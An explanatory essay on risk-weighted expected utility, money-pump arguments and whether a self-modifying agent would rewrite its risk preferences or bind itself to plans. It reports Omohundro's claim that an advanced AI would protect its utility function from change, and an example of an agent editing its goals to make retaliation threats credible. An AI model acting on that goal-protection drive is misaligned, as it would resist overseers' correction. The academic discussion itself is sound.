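# Binding plans in code versus rewriting risk preferences: can an artificial agent avoid sure losses without becoming an expected-utility maximizer?

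## Risk attitudes that break the independence axiom, and the sure loss they can cause

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses under uncertainty. Economists use it to model people, and computer scientists use it to design artificial agents. Its most disputed axiom, independence, rules out certain attitudes to risk that many people have and that a builder might want a machine to have. The main argument for the axiom is that an agent that breaks it can make a series of choices, each sensible by its own preferences, that leave it worse off, whatever happens by chance, than an option it could have had for free. One remedy is to rewrite the agent's risk preferences so that they obey the axiom. Another is to keep the preferences and bind the agent's later choices to a plan, which may be far easier for a program than for a person. A small example with two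 coins and a few sums of money shows the problem that either remedy has to fix.

### Lotteries and the axiom

A lottery, in this literature, is any set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A raffle ticket is a lottery, and so is a certain $30, which has only one possible outcome. An expected-utility agent, or EU agent, has one fixed utility function u that assigns a number to every outcome, and it ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of those numbers:

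EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) lists four axioms that together yield expected-utility maximization. Completeness means the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z. Continuity excludes outcomes so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of them outweighs everything else.

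The fourth axiom is independence. Suppose an agent prefers lottery A to lottery B. Independence then requires it to prefer some chance of A to the same chance of B if both options otherwise give the same third lottery, C. This must hold whatever C is. The rationale is that the agent gets C with the same probability under both options, so C seems to be no reason to favour either.

Many people violate the independence axiom. In a problem that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, they prefer $1 million for sure to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The two options in each pair share an 89% chance of the same outcome, which is $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. An expected-utility maximizer ignores this shared part, so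 it cannot prefer the sure $1 million in the first pair and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

Risk aversion alone does not violate the independence axiom. An agent whose utility function flattens as money grows still ranks gambles by their average utility, so it satisfies the axiom however sharply the function curves. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to have this kind of risk aversion, so that extra resources matter less and less to them. It recommends utility functions of the form 1 − e^(−αw), where w is wealth and α sets the degree of caution. With α at 0.01, an agent prefers $40 for sure (expected utility 0.330) to an even chance of $100 or nothing (0.316).

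### Weighting the probabilities

Risk-weighted expected utility, or REU, puts the caution somewhere else. The philosopher Lara Buchak set the theory out in a 2013 book; it belongs to a family, rank-dependent utility, that the economist John Quiggin began in 1982. An REU agent has a utility function u and also a weighting function r, which turns probabilities into weights and rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. To value a lottery, the agent lists the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. It starts from the utility of the worst, since it is certain to do at least that well, and then adds each further step up in utility, multiplied by r of the chance of getting that far:

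REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

Here Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or better. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. If r(p) < p, the agent gives uncertain gains less weight than their probability, so it is cautious even when its utility function is linear.

Suppose an agent's utility is the number of dollars it receives and its weighting function is r(p) = p². It gives a one-half chance a weight of 0.25 and a three-quarter chance a weight of 0.5625. A is $30 for sure, B is a fair coin flip for $100 or nothing, and C is $100 for sure. The mixtures "A-or-C" and "B-or-C" each start with a separate fair coin flip. In both mixtures, tails on this first flip pays C, while heads gives A in "A-or-C" and B in "B-or-C".

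| Lottery | Possible results | REU |
|---|---|---|
| A | $30 for certain | 30 |
| B | $100 or $0, one half each | 0.25 × 100 = 25 |
| A-or-C | $30 or $100, one half each | 30 + 0.25 × 70 = 47.50 |
| B-or-C | $100 with probability ¾, $0 with probability ¼ | 0.5625 × 100 = 56.25 |

The agent values A $5 more than B when choosing between them alone, but values B $8.75 more than A behind the first coin, which violates independence. Splitting the $100 into a first $30 and a further $70 shows why. When the agent chooses between A and B alone, A raises the chance of the first $30 from a half to certainty, which is worth 30 × (1 − 0.25) = $22.50, and gives up the half chance of the other $70, worth 70 × 0.25 = $17.50. Behind the coin, even B leaves the agent with a three-quarter chance of the first $30, so A's guarantee adds only 30 × (1 − 0.5625), about $13.13, while the loss on the other $70 grows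 to 70 × (0.5625 − 0.25), about $21.88.

How good C is makes all the difference. If C paid nothing, the agent would prefer A-or-C, by 7.50 to 6.25. At a C of $65 the two mixtures tie at 38.75, and above that B wins. Independence forbids any such tipping point. (The same r also produces Allais's pattern if utility is the square root of dollars: the values are 1,000 against about 992 in the first pair, and about 12 against 22 in the second.)

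*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) notes that Buchak's theory satisfies stochastic dominance: the agent prefers one lottery to another if the first offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome and a better chance of reaching some level. In a single choice, then, an REU agent will never pick $95 or −$5 on a coin toss when it could have $100 or $0 on the same toss. If it ends up with $95 or −$5 anyway, the cause must be the order of the choices and chance events.

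### The agent in a decision tree

A decision tree is a diagram of choices and chance events in the order they occur, and a plan fixes a choice for every point in the tree that the agent might reach. Suppose the agent is about to toss the first coin. It gets C if the coin lands tails, and it may choose between A and B if the coin lands heads. Someone now offers it a lock, which costs $5 and commits it to B on heads. Square brackets mark the agent's choices, and round brackets mark the coins.

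```
[start]
  |
  +-- lock in B, pay $5 --> (coin 1) -- heads --> B less $5: $95 or -$5, by coin 2
  |                            |
  |                            +------- tails --> C less $5: $95
  |
  +-- wait, pay nothing --> (coin 1) -- heads --> [choose] -- A: $30
                               |                     |
                               |                     +------- B: $100 or $0, by coin 2
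                               |
                               +------- tails --> C: $100
```

At the start, the agent values the plan to wait and take B most, at 56.25. The lock comes second. With it, the agent gains $95 with probability three quarters and loses $5 otherwise, so the lock is worth −5 + 0.5625 × 100 = 51.25. The plan to wait and take A comes last, at 47.50. What the agent does next depends on how it takes its later choice into account.

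A naive agent picks the best plan without asking whether it will follow through. It waits, intending to take B. If the coin lands heads, it re-evaluates the two options, values A at 30 and B at 25, and takes A. It has then followed A-or-C, the plan it ranked last. This is not a sure loss, because the agent holds $30 and B might have paid nothing.

Forcing a sure loss on the naive agent takes a second fee, as in a scheme from the essay *On The Independence Axiom*. The agent starts with A-or-C and, before the first coin flip, is offered B in place of A for $1. It pays because it values B-or-C at 55.25 after the fee and A-or-C at 47.50. If the coin lands heads, it is offered A in place of B for another $1, and it pays again because it prefers $29 to a gamble it values at $25. It ends up with $28 on heads or $99 on tails, whereas refusing both offers would have left it with $30 or $100. Knowing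 the whole tree beforehand would not have prevented the loss, because the agent planned to keep B without checking whether it would follow that plan.

The sophisticated agent uses backward induction. It starts at the last choice, predicts what it will do there, and treats that prediction as a fact when it decides earlier. The two-fee scheme fails against this agent, which foresees the swap back, values the whole detour at 45.75, and keeps A-or-C for free. In the tree with the lock, the same foresight costs it money. It knows it would take A on heads, so it does not believe it would carry out the plan to wait and take B. Waiting therefore means A-or-C, at 47.50. The lock is worth 51.25 after the $5 fee, so the agent pays. It would pay anything up to $8.75, the gap between the lock's value before the fee, 56.25, and 47.50.

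| | Heads, then heads | Heads, then tails | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $5 for the lock | $95 | −$5 | $95 |
| Waits and takes B | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Waits and takes A | $30 | $30 | $100 |

The first row is $5 below the second in every column. This is a sure loss, because whatever the chance outcome, the agent ends up worse off than under another plan available to it. According to *On The Independence Axiom*, sophisticated agents are immune to exploitation because they never form a plan that they will later abandon. This is true of the two-fee scheme but false here, where the agent pays because it will not form a plan that it would later abandon.

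A resolute agent adopts the plan it ranks best at the start and keeps to it. It waits, and on heads it takes B, although it would prefer A by $5 if it were choosing afresh. It gets the full 56.25 without paying anyone. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this approach in a 1990 book. It is disputed whether a rational agent can do this with nothing to hold it to the plan, and Gustafsson rejects all six versions he finds in the literature.

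The ideas of naive and sophisticated choice are older than the debate about independence. Lotito's review *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* traces them to the economist Robert Strotz's work in the 1950s on consumers whose tastes change over time. The agent with the two coins, by contrast, applies the same u and the same r throughout. Only the lottery it evaluates changes, because after heads the $100 of C has dropped out of the calculation.

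### Why every violation has such a tree

The trouble does not depend on p² or on these particular sums. Howard Raiffa, an American decision theorist, gave the intuition in 1968 with an example that Lotito retells. An agent draws a ball from an urn that holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If the ball is orange, the agent gets some prize Q. If it is white, the agent chooses between $1 million for sure and a lottery that pays $5 million with probability 10/11. Before drawing, the agent announces what it will choose if the ball is white. Anyone who thinks that the choice after a white ball should not depend on Q, and that the announcement should match the choice, must make the same announcement for every Q. Allais's two problems are this urn problem with Q set first at $1 million and then at nothing.

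The economist Peter Hammond's *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988) turned the intuition into a theorem. As later writers usually state it, the theorem is that two requirements on behaviour in decision trees together imply independence. The first, separability, is that a choice depends only on what can still happen from that point on. The second, dynamic consistency, is that the agent later carries out the plan it judged best at the start. *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (2011) gives a formal version of dynamic consistency, drawn from McClennen, in which the best plans at every point in the tree are exactly the continuations of the plans that were best at the outset.

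Suppose an agent prefers A to B in a fresh choice. By separability, it also chooses A over B after heads, since C was possible only on tails. By dynamic consistency, its choice after heads matches the plan it judged best before the toss, so it preferred the plan "A on heads" to "B on heads". If the agent values a plan by the lottery the plan produces, it therefore prefers A-or-C to B-or-C. The same argument works for every C and every probability of heads, which gives the independence axiom.

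Valuing plans by their lotteries is a separate premise in this chain, which Lotito calls reduction. Lotito points out that an agent with Allais's preferences must give up at least one of reduction, dynamic consistency and separability. The naive agent gives up dynamic consistency. The resolute agent gives up separability, because C still matters to it after heads. The sophisticated agent, according to Lotito, keeps both and gives up reduction. It prefers B-or-C to A-or-C when someone offers the two as finished lotteries, but ends up with A-or-C, or with a costlier B-or-C, when it has to build them out of its own choices.

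Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restates the axioms as an unrestricted domain (the agent's rule covers every finite decision tree), consistency in subtrees, and consequentialism. By consequentialism he means that the shape of a tree makes no difference to which consequences the agent selects. Many decision theorists use the word for separability, which causes some confusion, since separability is closer to Hammond's consistency in subtrees. Together with continuity, the axioms imply expected utility. Hammond reasons about trees because people do not usually commit themselves irrevocably and so can change their minds, a possibility that theorists usually leave out by reducing a long decision to one choice of strategy. An agent made of code may be an exception, because it may be able to bind itself. Hammond has since kept his conclusion, and his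 updated test of rational preference in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022) again admits only preferences that satisfy independence.

### The money pump

Hammond's theorem concerns consistency, and an agent might not care about being inconsistent if it lost nothing by it. Money-pump arguments show what it could lose. On Gustafsson's definition, such an argument shows that an otherwise rational agent with the suspect preferences would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew the decision problem in advance.

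The last condition matters because an exploiter who wins only by knowing more than his victim has shown nothing about the victim's rationality. In the first published money pump, from 1955, a professor has circular preferences and always prefers the next contract he is offered to the one he holds. A dean sells him one contract after another, at $20 each, until he holds the original contract again and is $60 poorer. But a professor who knew that all three offers were coming could reason backwards from the last one, accept the first and refuse the second.

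Gustafsson's money pump for independence has nearly the same structure as the tree with the lock. The agent starts with the lottery B-or-C. The exploiter first offers to swap it for the same lottery with every outcome slightly worse, after which he makes no more offers. If the agent declines and the coin lands heads, he offers A in exchange for B. The agent foresees that it would accept A, and it prefers the worsened B-or-C to the A-or-C lottery that would result. It therefore accepts the first offer, and the exploiter gains the difference at no risk. The argument rests on six premises.

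| Premise | What it requires | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Backward induction | At points it can reach without a mistake, the agent predicts its own rational later choices and decides accordingly | It predicts that it will take A on heads |
| Unexploitability | The agent does not knowingly pay for what it could keep by refusing every offer | Paying $5 for B-or-C breaks this |
| Unidimensional continuity | If the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X to Y after some small loss on X | B-or-C beats A-or-C after any fee below $8.75 |
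| Decision-tree separability | Parts of the tree that the agent can no longer reach do not bear on its choice | After heads, C no longer counts |
| Possibility of the tree | An agent could face this sequence of choices | Two coins and a fee are enough |
| Preferential invulnerability | Preferences that force an agent to break a rational requirement in some possible situation are irrational in every situation | An agent that never meets the offer is at fault too |

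The assumptions in the table are enough to show that an agent is irrational if it prefers A to B but prefers B-or-C to A-or-C, as the agent with r(p) = p² does. To derive the stronger form of independence that expected utility needs, Gustafsson adds completeness, transitivity and a dominance principle. REU satisfies all three, so an REU agent can avoid the conclusion only by rejecting something in the table.

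The first three rows give it little support. Unidimensional continuity requires only that there be room for a fee, which here can be up to $8.75. The sophisticated agent's prediction about itself is correct. The weight of preferential invulnerability, however, depends on who is asking. A philosopher who wants to know which preferences are rational may agree with Gustafsson that rationality should not depend on which offers happen to arise. An engineer who wants to limit losses has good reason to ask how often the offer arises and how much the agent loses each time.

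The philosopher Johanna Thoma has argued that arguments of this kind rely on two standards at once. Under the first, the agent should pursue the best option available at each moment. Under the second, it should do well by the prospects it had at the beginning. After heads, the first standard requires A and the second requires B. Gustafsson replies that the pump is meant to expose this conflict, which an EU agent never faces. His reply works against someone who accepts both standards, but a resolute agent accepts only the second and a sophisticated agent only the first, so neither contradicts itself.

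Buchak and others also object that the sophisticated agent does nothing wrong when it pays, because the free plan was never open to it. At the start, it could not make itself take B later. Gustafsson concedes that paying is rational at that point. He criticizes the agent's preferences instead, because he thinks they are the only reason it cannot secure the free plan. But an agent with the same preferences would keep its $5 if it could fix its later choice for free.

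## Rewriting preferences and binding a plan: how the two differ

An agent made of code could fix its later choice by editing its own program. According to the best-known argument about such agents, it would make a more drastic edit, giving up its attitude to risk to become an expected-utility maximizer. It would then prefer B after heads anyway, so it would not need to fix that choice in advance.

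### Why a self-modifying agent might rewrite its preferences

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will develop certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One of them is a tendency to approximate rational economic behaviour. He gives the reasoning step by step in the transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009):

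1. A powerful system can change its own software, and it has a strong motive to do so, because a better algorithm improves its performance for the rest of its existence.
2. An agent that does not behave as if it maximized expected utility is open to exploitation. It can lose resources and gain nothing in return by its own values.
3. Markets and natural selection punish only the weaknesses that some competitor already exploits. A system that inspects its own design will also look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet.
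4. The system has an incentive to remove all of these weaknesses, if that does not cost too much.
5. At the limit of this process stands a rational economic agent, which maximizes expected utility.

Omohundro adds that such an agent will then protect its utility function from change, because a future self with different goals would stop pursuing its current ones.

Step 2 is slightly too strong as a general claim. Nobody has found a scheme that forces a sure loss on an agent that violates only continuity. The closest case is an agent that pays a fixed fee to remove an arbitrarily small risk. But this exception does not cover the agent with r(p) = p², which satisfies continuity and violates independence.

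Step 4 is weaker. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh accept that an AI could develop these drives but doubt that this is very likely. Calculating the expected utility of every action takes too much computation, so a real agent gets only part of the benefit of becoming rational. Becoming rational may also look dangerous to the agent, because an expected-utility maximizer sacrifices everything outside its utility function for the smallest gain inside it, and an agent that understands itself poorly might leave something out. Groups of agents may agree to forgo individual rationality to hold together. And an agent that is exploitable in theory may lose little in practice. People fall for extended warranties, yet they rarely lose money repeatedly to the same trick. Armstrong and his colleagues also treat humans as a test case, since most humans make little effort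 to become more rational. That evidence is thin, because a program, unlike a human, can perhaps edit its attitude to risk.

Still, the incentive in step 4 does not depend entirely on exploiters. If nobody sells a lock, the sophisticated agent with the two coins ends up with A-or-C, which it values $8.75 below the best plan in the same tree. By its own valuation, it would gain if it could change what it does after heads, even though nobody has taken money from it and its result is not a sure loss.

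Stuart Armstrong put the argument more carefully in a 2015 post, *Closest stable alternative preferences*. He starts from what he calls almost a theorem, that an expected-utility maximizer is stable when it can modify itself or build successors. It judges a successor by its own utility function, and a successor with the same function will usually do best by that standard. Armstrong's conditions are that other agents care only about the agent's decisions and not its internal structure, that nobody puts it under social pressure to become something else, that its limited computing power does not affect its motivations, and that problems such as whether it can trust itself do not interfere.

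Armstrong thinks the result is somewhat stronger in the opposite direction. An agent that does not maximize expected utility is under pressure to turn itself into an agent "isomorphic with an expected utility maximiser", meaning one that makes the same decisions as a maximizer, whatever its internal workings. The pressure depends on how often the agent meets situations in which its preferences lead to a loss, and ranges from none for an agent that makes a single decision to a great deal for one that makes trillions of related decisions.

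### The step that leaves out binding

If all of this is true, the agent has a reason to stop making choices that leave it worse off. Step 5 also requires that changing its preferences be the only way to stop. But at least in a decision tree that it foresees, an agent that can edit its code well enough to replace its weighting function can also make a smaller edit and insert the instruction "if the first coin lands heads, take B".

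Armstrong himself describes two ways to avoid such losses without changing the preferences. One is an "unlosing agent", which follows its original preferences but keeps a record of its past decisions and chooses differently whenever it would otherwise violate transitivity or independence in a way that would hurt it. In the two-fee scheme, this agent pays for the first swap but refuses the second, because it can tell from its record that paying both fees would leave it worse off than refusing both offers.

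The other way out is an "ultra choice", in which the agent chooses once, at the start, among all the possible maps from observations to actions. In the example, one map sends "heads" to B and another sends "heads" to A, and the agent picks the map to B because it prefers the resulting lottery. Since the agent makes no later choice, there is no later point at which violating independence could harm it. This works only if something binds the agent to follow the map after the coin lands.

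Binding makes a later deviation from a plan impossible or costly. It leaves u and r as they were and changes the agent's later options or their costs. Rewriting replaces the agent's risk preferences with expected-utility ones for all future choices, which changes what the agent wants but leaves every option open. Rewriting works even in trees the agent never thought of, whereas a simple lock covers only the trees for which someone wrote it. How far binding can reach beyond those trees is a harder question. Binding also needs more protection after heads, because the bound agent still prefers A at that point and would pay up to $5 to undo the lock.

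Rewriting and binding both succeed in the two-coin tree. If the agent replaces r(p) = p² with r(p) = p and keeps utility equal to dollars, its successor is risk-neutral. After heads, the successor values B at $50 and A at $30, so it takes B without being bound to the plan. The bound agent also takes B, because its code allows no other choice. Both carry out the plan that the original agent valued at 56.25, and neither pays a fee.

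Suppose someone offers only A or B, with no first coin and no C. The bound agent still has its old preferences and takes A. The risk-neutral successor takes B, which the original agent values at $25, compared with $30 for A. If the successor already holds A, it will also pay $19 to swap it for B, since $81 or −$19 on a fair coin still averages $31. The original agent values that result at $6, which is $24 less than it values keeping A.

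Omohundro's own remarks about goals count against rewriting risk preferences. He warns that if a change to a system's software subtly alters its goals, the system may, from its current perspective, behave badly for its entire future. He applies this warning to the utility function, which the agent protects, but treats violations of the expected-utility axioms as defects for the agent to remove. For an agent with r(p) = p², though, caution about unlikely gains is part of how it ranks its prospects, just as its liking for money is. The argument for calling this caution a defect was that it leads to sure losses. If the agent can avoid those losses and stay cautious, it has the same reason to protect r as to protect u.

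The line between the two remedies is less clear when an agent binds itself by changing its utility function. In an example Omohundro credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, an agent in a conflict adds a term to its utility function that values retribution against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating harms the agent too, and shows this to its opponent. This makes the threat credible, and the opponent may hold back. Armstrong's condition about internal structure also fails here, since the opponent responds to the agent's internal structure as well as its behavior.

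### Deriving a utility function from the best plan

Binding and rewriting are closely related mathematically. If an REU agent's weighting function r is convex, meaning that its slope never falls as the probability rises, as with p², then for any single tree the agent's best plan maximizes the expectation of some ordinary utility function, which we can call the local utility function.

For simplicity let utility be dollars, as in the example. (For any other u, measure the outcomes in utility instead.) Let m and M be the worst and best outcomes that any plan in the tree can produce, and let F(x) be the probability that a plan pays x or less, so that 1 − F(x) is its chance of paying more than x. The REU formula adds up steps between outcomes, each multiplied by the weight of getting past it, and this is the same as an integral:

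REU(F) = m + ∫ r(1 − F(x)) dx, from m to M

Write F* for the distribution of the best plan and define the local utility function v by its slope:

v′(x) = r′(1 − F*(x))

Here r′ is the slope of r. An extra dollar at the level x has weight r′(p), where p is the probability that the best plan yields more than x.

The proof uses the fact that a convex curve lies on or above each of its tangent lines. For any two probabilities p and q,

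r(q) ≥ r(p) + r′(p)·(q − p)

Let F be the distribution of any other plan in the tree. At each x, set p = 1 − F*(x) and q = 1 − F(x), so that q − p = F*(x) − F(x). Integrating both sides from m to M gives

REU(F) − REU(F*) ≥ ∫ v′(x)·[F*(x) − F(x)] dx

The expected value of v under a plan is v(m) + ∫ v′(x)·[1 − F(x)] dx, so the integral on the right is the expected v of the other plan minus the expected v of the best plan. Turning the inequality round,

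E*[v] − E[v] ≥ REU(F*) − REU(F) ≥ 0

where E* is the expectation under the best plan and E the expectation under the other one. The last step holds because F* is the best plan. So no plan in the tree has a higher expected v than the best plan. If the agent strictly prefers the best plan to some other plan, the expected-v maximizer does too, and by at least as wide a margin.

In the two-coin tree, r′(p) = 2p, and the best plan has a three-quarter chance of paying more than x for every x from $0 up to $100. So v is a straight line with slope 1.5 over that range. Below $0, which the agent can reach only by buying the lock, the slope is 2. With v(0) = 0, the expected values of v are 112.50 for waiting and taking B, 104.38 for buying the lock and 97.50 for waiting and taking A. This is the same order as under REU.

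The choice between A and B alone gives a different function. The best plan is A, which is certain to pay more than x for every x below $30 and certain not to for any x above it. The slope is 2 up to $30 and zero afterwards. On this function A is worth 60, while B gives 60 or 0 with equal chances and is worth 30. The flat part fits this one choice, but someone who lived by it would not walk across the street to turn $30 into $1,000. (Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average result in the worst given fraction of cases, has a local utility function of this shape too.)

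The convexity of r also makes v concave, meaning the slope of v never rises with x. As x increases, the chance of getting more than x falls, and so does the slope of r at that chance. So the expected-utility agent that imitates a cautious REU agent is cautious too, or neutral, as it is between $0 and $100 in the two-coin tree.

### Local utility in economics

This construction dates back to Machina (1982), *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*. Because experiments showed people systematically violating the axiom, Machina examined how much of the economics built on expected utility could do without it. In his approach, as Bardsley (1993) summarizes it in *Local utility functions*, an agent maximizes a value that varies smoothly with the probabilities but need not be linear in them. When two lotteries differ only a little, the difference in their expected local utility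 approximates the difference in value, much as a tangent approximates a short stretch of a curve. The function v is Machina's local utility function taken at the best plan. Machina also showed that an agent dislikes every spread of outcomes that leaves the average unchanged if and only if its local utility functions are concave. *Local Utility and Multivariate Risk Aversion* extends this result to outcomes with several dimensions.

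Bardsley adds that the local utility function changes when the risk changes a lot, so in general it need not rank distant alternatives correctly. If r is convex, the tangent inequality holds for plans at any distance from the best one, so the local function always compares them with the best plan correctly. Without convexity, the comparison can be wrong. For example, an agent with r(p) = √p, which gives extra weight to small chances of a gain, values an even chance of $100 at 70.71 and prefers it to $60 for sure. But its local utility function at that choice is a straight line from $0 to $100, which ranks the sure $60 above the gamble because the gamble's expected value is only $50.

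Bernard, Chen and Vanduffel (2013), in *Rationalizing Investors Choice*, reach a similar result without restricting the shape of r. Their investor can buy any pattern of payoffs at a fixed future date, at market prices and within a budget. They assume only that the investor judges portfolios by the probability distribution of wealth and prefers more wealth to less. Suppose two states are equally likely, and a dollar paid in one costs more than a dollar paid in the other. An investor who planned to be richer in the expensive state could swap the two payoffs, keep the same distribution and have money left over. So the best portfolio pays less in states where dollars cost more. Any concave utility function whose slope at each payoff equals the price of a dollar in that state then ranks this portfolio first among all those the investor can afford.

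With a continuous range of states and prices, only one concave function does this, up to a change of scale. Its slope at x is a function of 1 − F(x), as in the derivation of v, but here that function describes the distribution of market prices, not the investor's weights. The result covers even investors who follow cumulative prospect theory, a descriptive model in which people may seek risk when they face losses. Bernard and colleagues use the result to estimate investors' risk aversion and do not propose discarding the other theories, which economists developed mainly to compare gambles. Their investor buys one contract and does not trade afterwards, so the result supports the equivalence for one fixed problem. When prices change, the utility function that explains the same investor's choice generally changes too.

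### One tree and two trees

Within one tree, binding the best plan and adopting its local utility function lead to the same choices. An agent that adopts v at the start can choose freely at every later point, because an expected-utility maximizer carries out the plan it judged best. After heads, it values B at 75 and A at 45. The prediction that a self-modifying agent will come to act like an expected-utility maximizer is therefore true here under either remedy. Confirming it in this tree alone would not show whether the agent had adopted a new utility function or kept its old weighting function and bound itself to a plan.

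The two remedies come apart when one agent has to handle both trees, each as a separate problem. Let w be any utility function that rises with money. To take B in the two-coin tree, the agent must find B at least as good as A on average:

½·w(100) + ½·w(0) ≥ w(30)

C appears in both plans with the same probability, so it cancels. For the agent to take A when choosing between A and B alone, the opposite inequality must hold. Both inequalities can hold only if the two sides are equal, and a one-dollar change breaks the tie. Suppose A pays $31 instead of $30, but only in the two-coin tree. The original agent still prefers the plan with B in that tree, by 56.25 to 48.25, and still prefers the $30 A when it chooses between A and B alone. But w would now have to assign $31 a value no higher than B's, and B a value no higher than $30's, which is impossible if more money is better.

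The table below shows what four versions of the agent do in each problem. The figures are the original agent's valuations, and the bound agent gets its lock for free.

| Agent | Two-coin tree | A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original preferences, no lock available | A on heads (47.50) | A (30) |
| Original preferences, B bound on heads | B on heads (56.25) | A (30) |
| Rewritten with the straight-line function | B on heads (56.25) | B (25) |
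| Rewritten with the function that is flat above $30 | A on heads (47.50) | A (30) |

Only the bound agent gets the better result in both columns. Apart from the exact tie, no other utility function would do better than the two in the table. If the agent expected to face both problems and cared only about its total winnings, the problems would form one larger tree with its own local utility function, defined on the total.

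An agent might adopt the straight-line function until the coins have landed and then restore r. In effect this would be binding, since the new function would hold the agent to B only for the length of the tree. But the temporary successor would expect the restored agent to someday take a sure $30 over a gamble that the successor values at $50, so it would cancel the restoration if it could. The original agent would also have to prevent the successor from cancelling it.

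## Resolute choice: keeping to a plan without being forced

An agent that could do after heads what it had decided before the toss would need neither a lock nor a new utility function. It would wait and take B on heads, even though nobody enforces the plan and A is still available, so it would get the plan it values at 56.25 for free. McClennen's book on resolute choice, *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, defends the view that a rational agent can do this.

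### What the resolute agent gives up

Resolute choice gives up separability, the requirement that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. The table below varies the payoff for tails in the two-coin tree. In every row, the agent's options after heads are $30 for sure or a coin flip for $100 or nothing.

| Tails would have paid | Plan with A on heads | Plan with B on heads | Resolute agent after heads |
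|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 7.50 | 6.25 | A |
| $30 | 30 | 21.25 | A |
| $65 | 38.75 | 38.75 | either |
| $100 | 47.50 | 56.25 | B |

A sophisticated agent takes A in every row. The resolute agent switches at $65, so its choice when offered $30 depends on an amount that no one will pay.

A commenter under *On The Independence Axiom* finds this perverse, because an agent that violates separability satisfies its own preferences less well than it could in its present circumstances. Being pumped is bad for the same reason, the commenter argues, so it seems odd to care about pumps and drop separability. The parallel does not quite hold. The agent that pays $5 for the lock is $5 poorer on every path than it had to be. The agent that takes B over A is $70 richer on half the paths after heads and $30 poorer on the other half. It loses $5 only on a valuation that leaves C out, and whether to leave C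 out is the question in dispute.

### Machina's mother

In 1989 Machina published the best-known case for keeping C in. In his example, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a fair coin than hand it to either. That preference violates independence, because an expected-utility agent that values two outcomes equally must value a coin toss between them just as much.

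She tosses the coin and Abigail wins. If the mother now looks only at what can still happen, she has the same three options as before, and she still likes the toss best. So she tosses again, then has the same reason to toss once more, and nobody ever gets the treat. A sensible mother gives it to Abigail, because Benjamin has had his chance. Machina thinks agents whose preferences violate independence should treat their own past risks this way. A risk the agent has already borne is over, but it was part of what the agent chose and still affects what is best now.

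In the two-coin example, this means that after heads the agent compares A-or-C with B-or-C, as it did at the start, rather than A with B. B-or-C wins by 56.25 to 47.50, so the agent does not want to switch.

Gustafsson explains the mother differently. Because she cares about fairness, she treats "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her" as different outcomes, and so violates neither independence nor separability. His rule is to treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. The mother may surely care how Abigail came by the treat. But the agent with the two coins has a utility function defined on dollars, so $0 has the same utility whether or not tails would have paid $100. Machina's example therefore gives strong support to someone who cares how an outcome came about, and rather less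 to an agent that cares only about the final sum and whose caution comes from r.

### Taking B while preferring A

Gustafsson rejects six versions of resolute choice. In one, adopting the plan removes the ability to depart from it, which is a form of binding. The other five leave A available after heads. He calls the most direct of these the Counter-Preferential Approach and finds it in the work of the philosopher David Gauthier and of Buchak. After heads, the agent still prefers A by $5 but takes B anyway.

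He objects that the description of an outcome should include everything the agent cares about. If the agent cares about its plan, the comparison between A and B already takes that into account. If it still prefers A, choosing B is irrational.

Gauthier replies that following a plan can serve the agent's ends even against its present preference, provided that following it now is better than the prospect the agent would have had by never adopting it. This has some appeal for promises and exchanges of favours, but the two coins are a hard case for it. After heads, the plan gives the agent B, worth 25. Without the plan, the agent would have waited and taken A, a prospect worth 47.50 before the toss and 30 after heads. The plan fails the test on either value. Heads is the unlucky side of the coin, and an agent that applies the test after bad luck will often conclude that it should drop the plan.

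When the lock is on sale, the comparison at this moment instead favors keeping to the plan. An agent that did not trust itself would have bought the lock, and after heads it would now hold B less $5, worth 20. Keeping to the plan gives 25. So on this more charitable reading, Gauthier's reply supports the resolute agent in the very tree where a sure loss is a threat. Gustafsson answers that the comparison is out of date after heads, because the agent then gives up A by taking B, and the locked gamble it might have bought earlier is no longer on offer.

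The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou defends acting against one's preference in another kind of case. Her standard example is Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears a device that causes pain. Each week he can turn it up by a step too small to feel and receive $10,000. He prefers each step to staying put, yet at the top he would give back all the money to return to the bottom. His preferences run in a circle, so no choice can satisfy them all. Andreou argues that it can be rational for him to pick an acceptable setting and stop there, although he would prefer one more step. This is a good defence against money pumps for circular preferences, but it does not apply to the agent with the two coins, because that agent's ranking of lotteries has no circle and it makes only one choice after heads.

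One commenter under *On The Independence Axiom* asked what "prefers A" means for an agent that takes B, since we only observe what the agent chooses. Another answered that the agent would take A if A and B were its only options in a one-shot decision. This is true of the agent here, and it is easy to check for a program. But on this definition, the agent acts against its preference after heads only if its one-shot ranking still applies there, with C ignored, and separability is the claim that it does. For Gustafsson, a preference is something more, a disposition to rank the options in one's mind when comparing them. An agent that ranks A above B after heads, taking everything into account, and then takes B is hard to defend. A defender of resolute choice does better to deny that the agent has that ranking.

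### Changing the preference after heads

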